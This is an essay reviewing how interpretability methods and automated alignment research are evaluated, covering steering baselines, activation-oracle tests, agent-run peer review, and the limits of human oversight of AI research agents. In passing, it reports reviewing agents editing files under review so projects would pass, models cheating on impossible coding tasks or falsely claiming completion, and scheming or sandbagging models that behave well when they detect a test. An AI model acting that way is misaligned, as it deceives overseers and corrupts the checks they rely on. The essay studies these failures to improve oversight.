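A method that needs access to a network's internals should do better than one that doesn't. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set a harder standard for steering than *SAEScientist-Bench* by comparing steering methods with an ordinary request in the prompt. The request beat every steering method tested on two Gemma 2 models. SAE features were not competitive at steering or at detecting when a concept was present, and a simpler method, taking the difference between average activations, was better than SAE features at detection.

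AxBench measures how useful a method is, not whether an interpretation is true. A feature might really represent cats even if steering with it is a worse way to get a story about cats than prompting. Successful steering would also be ambiguous evidence, because it can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Baselines are still valuable because they keep researchers from crediting an internal method with something a prompt could have done.

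Karvonen and colleagues applied the same standard to explanations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and one of CHIVE's claims and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a tool that listed active SAE features, and a natural-language autoencoder, which wrote a description of each activation. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone for either target model. The results were much the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Letting Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning each tool's instructions and settings didn't help either.

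The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but misleading outputs cancelled the benefit. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question without connecting them. An AI judge found an explicit statement of the causal link in the autoencoder's output for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. The agent had to guess the causes from concepts that were active at the same time.

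Barez and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that activation oracles don't give interpretability agents clear gains, but the study supports a narrower claim. Its agent predicted the effects of prompt edits and did not search for hidden behaviours. It could only read activations, because patching or steering the model would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. In AuditBench, by contrast, activation oracles were among the strongest internal tools and improved on ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

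Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. When a model has learned to keep a secret word, an oracle may report a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, and the agent can guess that this is the secret. With a natural mistake like Gemma's, the cause is already in the prompt, but the tools rarely show how the parameter names led to the wrong answer.

Even successful uses of these tools may add less than they seem to. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some prompts in its training data had been translated into English but their replies had not. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A fair test would record what an agent suspects before it sees evidence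 from the model's internals.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that their evaluation has no direct use, since anyone with the model can run the edit. They see it as preparation for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. If a tool fails on questions whose answers people can check, there is little reason to trust it on the rest.

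### Rewarding useful methods

If usefulness can be scored, developers could train an AI to invent better methods. That is the idea behind *Prospects for alignment automation*, which Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, published in March 2025. He counts any method that uses a network's internals and improves on behavioural baselines as interpretability, whether or not it resembles current methods. The procedure is:

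1. Collect perhaps 25 tasks that involve predicting something about a target model, and hold some of them back.
2. A research agent uses the remaining tasks to develop an interpretability method.
3. Apply the method to the target model before anyone mentions the held-back tasks, and store what it produces. Training an SAE is a comparable step.
4. Another agent attempts each held-back task with and without the method and its stored output.
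5. Reward the research agent for any gain in accuracy and any saving in computation, averaged over the tasks, then let it try again.

In symbols, the reward for one task depends on

gain in accuracy = A_with − A_without,
saving in computation = C_without − C_with,

where A is the accuracy of the agent doing the task and C is the computation it uses. Suppose it scores 60 per cent with 100 units of computation by itself, and 70 per cent with 40 units when it has the method. The gain is 10 percentage points and the saving is 60 units. The computation for step 3 doesn't count, because the stored output serves every task. A method designed for one task would earn little, since the research agent doesn't know which tasks will come up.

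The tasks must have answers that take a lot of compute to predict from behaviour but little to validate. If a single run gave the answer, the agent would just run the model, and no method could save it much work. One suitable task is to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's performance. The exact answer, called the Shapley value, is the example's average contribution over every order in which the examples could be added. With 10 examples, calculating it requires the model's performance on all 1,024 subsets. But the researchers can calculate the answer once, store it and use it to score any number of methods, so each further check takes almost no compute.

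The proposal rules out AI judges as training targets. A research agent that needed a judge's approval would eventually learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the network, a danger shared by other verifiers that an AI is trying to satisfy. Ruling out judges excludes some of the most relevant tasks. To prevent scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims, researchers would like to search for situations that make a model behave badly. Recognising bad behaviour usually takes a judge, so the agent could apply its finished method to this problem only with limited optimisation.

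Suppose the search does produce methods far better than any that people have developed. Pfau gives odds for where progress would then stall for a year:

- 5 per cent: a full translation of the network into concepts that people understand.
- 35 per cent: new kinds of circuits, features or similar structures that explain much of the network's performance.
- 25 per cent: a collection of separate tools for separate tasks, with no systematic insight that human researchers could build on.
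- 15 per cent: better ways of optimising over inputs and outputs, which beat interpretability on every task.
- 20 per cent: something else.

On these odds, there is a 40 per cent chance that the reward would rise while researchers learned little about how the network works. He thinks an extra penalty for long or complicated descriptions might prevent this. But favouring short explanations also causes problems, as seen with the XOR networks, and he doesn't want to fix a definition of simplicity in advance.

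Even a successful method might miss long-term scheming, because it would learn to describe whatever structures help with the training tasks. If a model's secret goal extended ten times further ahead than any text in those tasks, nothing in training would have led the method to represent it. He is more hopeful about detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, because estimating what a model could achieve with a better prompt probably depends on some of the same structures. He expects automated interpretability research between 2027 and 2030, with 66 per cent confidence, but doesn't extend the argument to problems that nobody can yet state as a metric. He also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which concentrates on those problems.

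Nobody seems to have run the full procedure, but experiments with existing tools give some idea of how it might go. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the agent in step 4 never learns, although it has to use whatever unfamiliar output the method provides. AuditBench suggests this is a serious problem. Its agent often failed to benefit from tools that produced good evidence, and under the proposal those tools would have received no reward. Karvonen and colleagues' results raise a different worry. If current methods give no gain on some tasks, the research agent would start without any reward it could use to identify improvements.

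### Reviewing papers by running them

All these tests require someone to define the task beforehand. Most interpretability papers make claims that fit no benchmark, and Bai and colleagues automated part of peer review for such papers. Their system gives the code, data and written report to several agents with checklists. Some check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the code does what the report describes. Another repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the expected numbers, and a separate agent compares the outcomes. The review ends by testing whether the findings hold for another model or new data.

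Bai and colleagues tried this on 30 pieces of research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90 per cent had at least one fault that affected reproduction. In one project, the report gave a score of 0.66 for a circuit, but the reviewing agents got 0.72 because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The human reviewer found nothing wrong. In another project, on the indirect-object task, the report described the hypothesis as strongly supported, although the proposed circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, which means it slightly favoured the wrong name.

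When the agents could not run the code, their agreement with human experts fell by almost half, to about 45 per cent on average, whether they could read the code or only the report. The agents usually finished the full review of an AI-written project in less than 30 minutes, while people needed 2.2 hours on average across all the projects.

The system caught 67 of the 87 faults that people found. It also raised faults that they had not, partly because Bai and colleagues ran the agents three times and counted a fault if any run reported it, whereas only one person reviewed each project. The three reviewers also co-wrote the study. In early trials, the reviewing agents sometimes edited the files under review so that a project would pass, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had to restrict their access.

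A clean review means that the code runs, the results can be reproduced and the conclusions don't contradict them. Mechanist's study of belief could pass this review even if the head merely copies places from the prompt. The check on generalisation comes closest to testing the interpretation, but it was a common source of disagreement. To test whether a finding held for a larger model, the agents sometimes checked only that the early layers had a similar function, and the human experts did not accept this as evidence that the mechanism was the same. Chenhao Tan notes in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that human reviewers may also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. Someone would have to settle that question before a checklist could make agents judge generalisation consistently and correctly.

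## If experiments are cheap, does human judgement become the bottleneck?

Suppose an interpretability project takes 100 hours. People spend 30 of those hours working out what the results mean and reviewing the conclusions, and the other 70 writing code, running experiments and drafting the paper. If AI agents did those 70 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 30 hours, so it could run at most 3.3 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to human effort in AI-assisted work. If h is the share of the project that people still do at their old speed, and agents do the rest k times faster, then

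speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

| Share that people still do | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A patch in a small model already takes seconds, so faster patching would barely change these numbers. Halving the 30 hours of human work would raise the limit from 3.3 to 6.7.

The calculation assumes that people have the same amount to review as before. Suppose the 30 hours cover ten results at three hours each. If an agent produces 40 results because extra sweeps take it almost no time, people have 120 hours of reviewing to do, and the project takes longer than it did without the agent. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes this imbalance in research generally. An AI can write an analysis in moments, but a researcher may have to read the original sources, reproduce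 the result or consult another expert to find out whether it is reliable. Better models can help with checking, but they may also produce more to check.

But researchers could use the extra runs to test the same ten results with more controls and more kinds of ablation, instead of reviewing everything an agent can produce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a similar idea in computing, Gustafson's law, which concerns using extra computing power to solve larger problems rather than to solve the same ones sooner. The project would still take at least 30 hours, but its conclusions would be better supported.

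AI reviewers can take over some of the human work, but much may remain. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 Pro to construct a mathematical counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. Asking models to criticise the proposed solution reduced false claims of success but did not catch every error. People still had to review a long and intricate argument, which they found extremely tedious. The model's replies also took longer during verification, averaging about 36 minutes compared with 26 during exploration.

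### Reviewing while the agents work

Carlsmith thinks people can review research without holding it up. Agents would keep working while people evaluate their output, and people would step in only if they found a problem. In a later comment, Carlsmith added that research could probably speed up radically even if people wanted to review and understand all of it.

This arrangement saves waiting time but doesn't reduce the hours of review. If agents produce a result every ten minutes and each result takes three hours to judge, keeping up would take 18 people working constantly. By the time a single reviewer had judged the first result, the agents would have produced 18 more, some of which might depend on it. If the reviewer rejected the first result, interpretability agents could repeat the affected experiments quickly, whereas a biologist might lose months of laboratory work. People would still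 have to reconsider any conclusions they had drawn in the meantime.

### Two repeatable measurements

How much human work remains depends partly on how far experiments can replace human judgement. John Wentworth objected, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, that Carlsmith had underestimated the role of conceptual thinking in ordinary empirical science.

Wentworth wanted to know how long neurons take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to each other. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as he could tell, the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between two neurons and assuming that this happens mainly through reabsorption. He thinks most of it drifts out of the gap instead, so the measurement accurately shows how quickly the chemical leaves the gap but not how quickly neurons reabsorb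 it.

He then imagined a scientist who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, and most give about 10 milliseconds, but she can still reproduce the 1-millisecond result. She concludes that biology is messy and that measurements sometimes depend on the method. Nobody has stated the assumption, so it never occurs to her that the people who reported 1 millisecond were wrong about what they had measured.

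Self-repair causes the same kind of disagreement in interpretability. The layer that adds 2 to a word's logit is an example, since ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Both numbers are repeatable. Someone who takes 0.6 as the layer's contribution to the intact model is wrongly assuming that later layers behave the same after the ablation, and repeating the ablation will not reveal the mistake.

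Carlsmith replied that noticing a hidden assumption takes conceptual thinking, but he classifies research by how people can evaluate it. If an AI suggested that the chemical leaves the gap before neurons reabsorb it, biologists could probably test that. They would still have to understand what they wanted to measure well enough to tell which method came closer to measuring it.

This reply works even better for patching than for neurotransmitters. Once someone suspects the later layers, an experimenter can hold them at their original activations, repeat the ablation and see whether the loss approaches 2. On a small model this takes seconds. A loss near 2 would show that changes in the later layers account for the gap, but distinguishing repair from counterweights would require another experiment.

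### A report that nothing is missing

Wentworth wasn't satisfied, because a useful research assistant also has to point out when an analysis lacks an important idea. He can usually verify a gap that an AI identifies, but if it answers that the analysis looks good, he can't verify that nothing is missing. He says language models already fail him this way, because they don't mention the confusion when he shows them a conceptually confused account. When they summarise papers, they tend to repeat the papers' misreadings of the data.

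Suppose an agent reports that an attention head copies names and that it has found no other explanation. If the agent had suggested that the head copies any word that occurs once, it could have tested that with a few sentences about objects. But no patching experiment can test the claim that there are no other explanations.

Carlsmith's argument is strongest when someone has stated a specific doubt, because interpretability can test it faster than most sciences could. Fast experiments help less when nobody has thought of the right doubt, which is where Wentworth's argument is strongest. They can still help a little, since an unexpected number may make someone suspicious. Wang and colleagues, for example, noticed the backup heads in GPT-2 small only after ablating the main ones. But Wentworth's imaginary scientist also got an unexpected number and explained it away.

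Other participants suggested ways to narrow the disagreement. Steven Byrnes thought some scientists are good at judging ideas from hints and indirect evidence, and then collect more direct evidence until everyone else accepts the conclusion. If so, fast experiments would save more time in convincing others than in finding ideas. Ryan Greenblatt proposed the modest standard that an AI should raise important considerations about as reliably as human researchers do. Wentworth objected that nobody could verify whether training had achieved this.

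Carlsmith answered that companies face much the same difficulty when they want an AI to suggest better model designs, so they have a commercial reason to solve it. Wentworth roughly agreed, and added that if training on measurable rewards doesn't make AI good at conceptual work, it won't make AI very good at normal science either. They still disagree, mostly about whether current training methods will be enough.

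Researchers can measure how often an AI reviewer misses flaws, even though nobody can verify a particular report that it found none. Carlsmith's essay suggests planting subtle mistakes in research and seeing whether people can find them with AI help. Researchers could do the same with patching studies, for example by using a corrupted prompt that can't reveal the claimed function. Suppose 40 of 100 interpretations are flawed, and an AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. It passes 60 sound interpretations and 4 flawed ones, so about 6 per cent of those it passes are flawed.

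That estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and people can only plant kinds of flaws they have already thought of. If the reviewer catches 20 per cent of the flaws that arise naturally, it will pass 32 flawed interpretations along with the 60 sound ones, so about 35 per cent of those it passes will be wrong.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Wentworth worries about what a single analysis leaves out. In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens when people rely on a large body of automated research to decide whether an AI is safe. They argue that this research could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if the research agents are not scheming.

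Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but it can still be easy to supervise. People can easily judge whether a picture contains a bus, for example, without being able to define one precisely. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is judging how relevant a test on a specially trained model is to whether a future AI will scheme.

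By these definitions, calculating a patching effect is crisp. Deciding whether the result means that a head copies names is fuzzier, but people can supervise it fairly well if they have good rival explanations to test. Deciding whether we can learn anything about a model's successor from a circuit for deception in today's model is much harder. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look crisp often contain small judgements, such as how to build a test environment or present the results. In a patching study, for example, someone has to choose the corrupted prompt.

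In most sciences, later work corrects many errors of judgement. Most physicists accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, which is encouraging for claims about circuits. But if an assessment wrongly concludes that an AI is safe, people may deploy it before research exposes the error.

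### Errors that people may not catch

Human researchers also make undetected mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be harder to find. Intervening on the network helps with some of these more than others.

Training agents on human approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss. A patch gives the same result however persuasive the report is, so this is less of a problem if someone other than the agent chooses the patch. An agent that chooses its own patches can learn to run tests that its explanation will pass. Agents also behave badly when a task has no honest solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. An interpretability agent may face a similar situation when it has to describe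 a component that has no simple function.

Agents may also make mistakes that people don't, so reviewers won't know to look for them. Interventions probably help most here, because a wrong prediction fails regardless of the reasoning behind it. They help less if the mistake is in the test itself. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. If the model then behaves well because it recognises the test, repeating the experiment will give the same reassuring result.

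A third worry is that an AI's argument may depend on concepts people can't follow. They could still test its predictions, as a person can test a weather forecast without understanding the equations behind it. For example, the AI might predict the effects of 1,000 patches that nobody has run yet. If the predictions are right, its account is useful for patches of that kind. But people would need some reason to think the account still applies in circumstances nobody can test, and they may not be able to evaluate that reason.

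Interventions help least with the fourth problem, which is that AI agents tend to share errors. Copies of one model have the same weights, and even different models may have learned from similar data. Ten copies that all overlook self-repair will misread the same ablation, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Fast experiments also worsen a problem that Bowkis and colleagues raise in their introduction, which is that agents produce more research, so reviewers have less time for each piece and more connections between results to consider.

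### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared errors matter most when people combine many results into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming. Together, the papers would be very reassuring if their possible errors were independent, but much less so if they all relied on one theory of how AI agents behave.

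An invented calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest AI always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. The AI passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI would have had a (1/2)^10 chance of doing so, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that it is scheming falls to

(0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02 per cent.

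Now suppose all ten tests use the same SAE to detect deception, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the SAE has no feature for the kind of deception that matters. If the feature is missing, a scheming AI will pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten is then 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10 per cent, and the probability that an AI that passes them all is scheming is about 2.5 per cent. That is 100 times the first estimate, even though nobody made a mistake in any individual test.

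A thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce the 2.5 per cent probability of scheming, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the SAE fails. Splitting the original ten tests between two methods would reduce it to about 0.4 per cent, if each method has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing.

Real dependencies are harder to identify than a shared SAE. Bowkis and colleagues trace them to the agents, to biases that human reviewers share, and to common methods and assumptions in the research. Three papers can also be dependent as a group even if no two of them are. Asking an agent to select the few most important papers makes the results easier to combine, but then people have to trust its selection. Methods from other safety fields may help, such as Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but people can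 only map the dependencies they know about.

### Two proposed remedies

When people can't supervise a task well, one option Bowkis and colleagues discuss is to train agents on related tasks with better feedback and hope that the skill transfers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become better at designing new ones. In interpretability, an agent could learn to predict the effects of patches, but people would still have to judge whether it had become better at choosing informative patches, which is the kind of judgement they lacked to begin with.

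The other remedy, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided. In one version, two agents debate a conclusion until the dispute depends on a single point that a person can decide. If the agents disagree about what a patch will do, running it can settle the point. But some points will still need judgement, such as how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Existing methods also lack a way to recombine uncertain answers that share assumptions.

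Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose several experiments. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team uses agents to help find them. In another, an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and scores well if a second agent can use them to predict the conclusions of the original work. People would have less to read, but a mistake shared by the original papers could carry over into the new studies.

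### Dividing the work

People can limit the reviewing by choosing the questions and auditing a random sample of the answers. If they check 60 results and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all the results have faults they would recognise. At three hours per result, the audit takes 180 hours whether the agents produced 1,000 results or 100,000. It gives a good estimate of an agent's general reliability but would probably miss a single disastrous error, since a sample of 60 from 1,000 results has only a 6 per cent chance of including any particular one.

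Agents can also check one another's work for faults. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) tests a version of this on mathematical solutions. One part of the system searches a solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another part judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. People review only the solutions that pass this check.

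Nie and colleagues' results support Wentworth's point that specific faults are easier to check. They asked the same model to judge either a whole solution or one proposed error. When given a randomly chosen pair of one good and one bad case, the model ranked them correctly 68 per cent of the time for whole solutions and 90 per cent for proposed errors.

The amount of human review depends on how many solutions are valid in the first place. On average, the number that people must read for each valid one they receive is

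reviews = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)),

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, t is the share of invalid ones that the system rejects, and f is the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. Suppose p and f are both 5 per cent. Without any filter, people would read 20 solutions for each valid one. On a set of competition problems, having one model vote repeatedly on the whole solution gave a t of 38.4 per cent, which would reduce the number to 13.3. Separating the search for errors from the judging raised t to 70.4 per cent, for 6.9 reviews. Extra training for the part that judges errors raised it to 89.6 per cent, for 3.1.

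Compared with voting, the two-part system reduced the number of invalid solutions people had to review by 46 per cent across all the benchmarks, and by 57 per cent with the extra training. On research-level problems, which were harder, even the trained version let through about 38 per cent of the invalid solutions when it was allowed to reject 5 per cent of the valid ones. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond an AI's ability.

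An interpretability team could copy this arrangement by having one agent propose rival explanations and another design an intervention to test each. The second agent would have an advantage over its counterpart in mathematics because it could run an experiment instead of relying on an argument. The first would have a harder job, because a patching study may contain no trace of the explanation its author overlooked, whereas a mathematical proof contains the steps that might be wrong. Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap in what the two agents miss, though probably less than pairing people with models would.

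Evidence on teams that combine people and AI comes from another field. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues, in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams of people scored 94 per cent, people with AI assistance 91 per cent, and teams led by AI about 37 per cent. AI assistance therefore made little difference to accuracy, although it might still have saved time. Agents are improving, so the low score for AI-led teams may be out of date. Interpretability experiments are also easier to rerun than many others.

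Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which non-experts try to solve research problems that others have already solved, with help from agents that haven't seen the answers. People might choose every experiment in some teams and review only the conclusions in others. For an interpretability version, researchers could use networks with known mechanisms and record how often each team finds the right explanation and how many hours of human work it needs.
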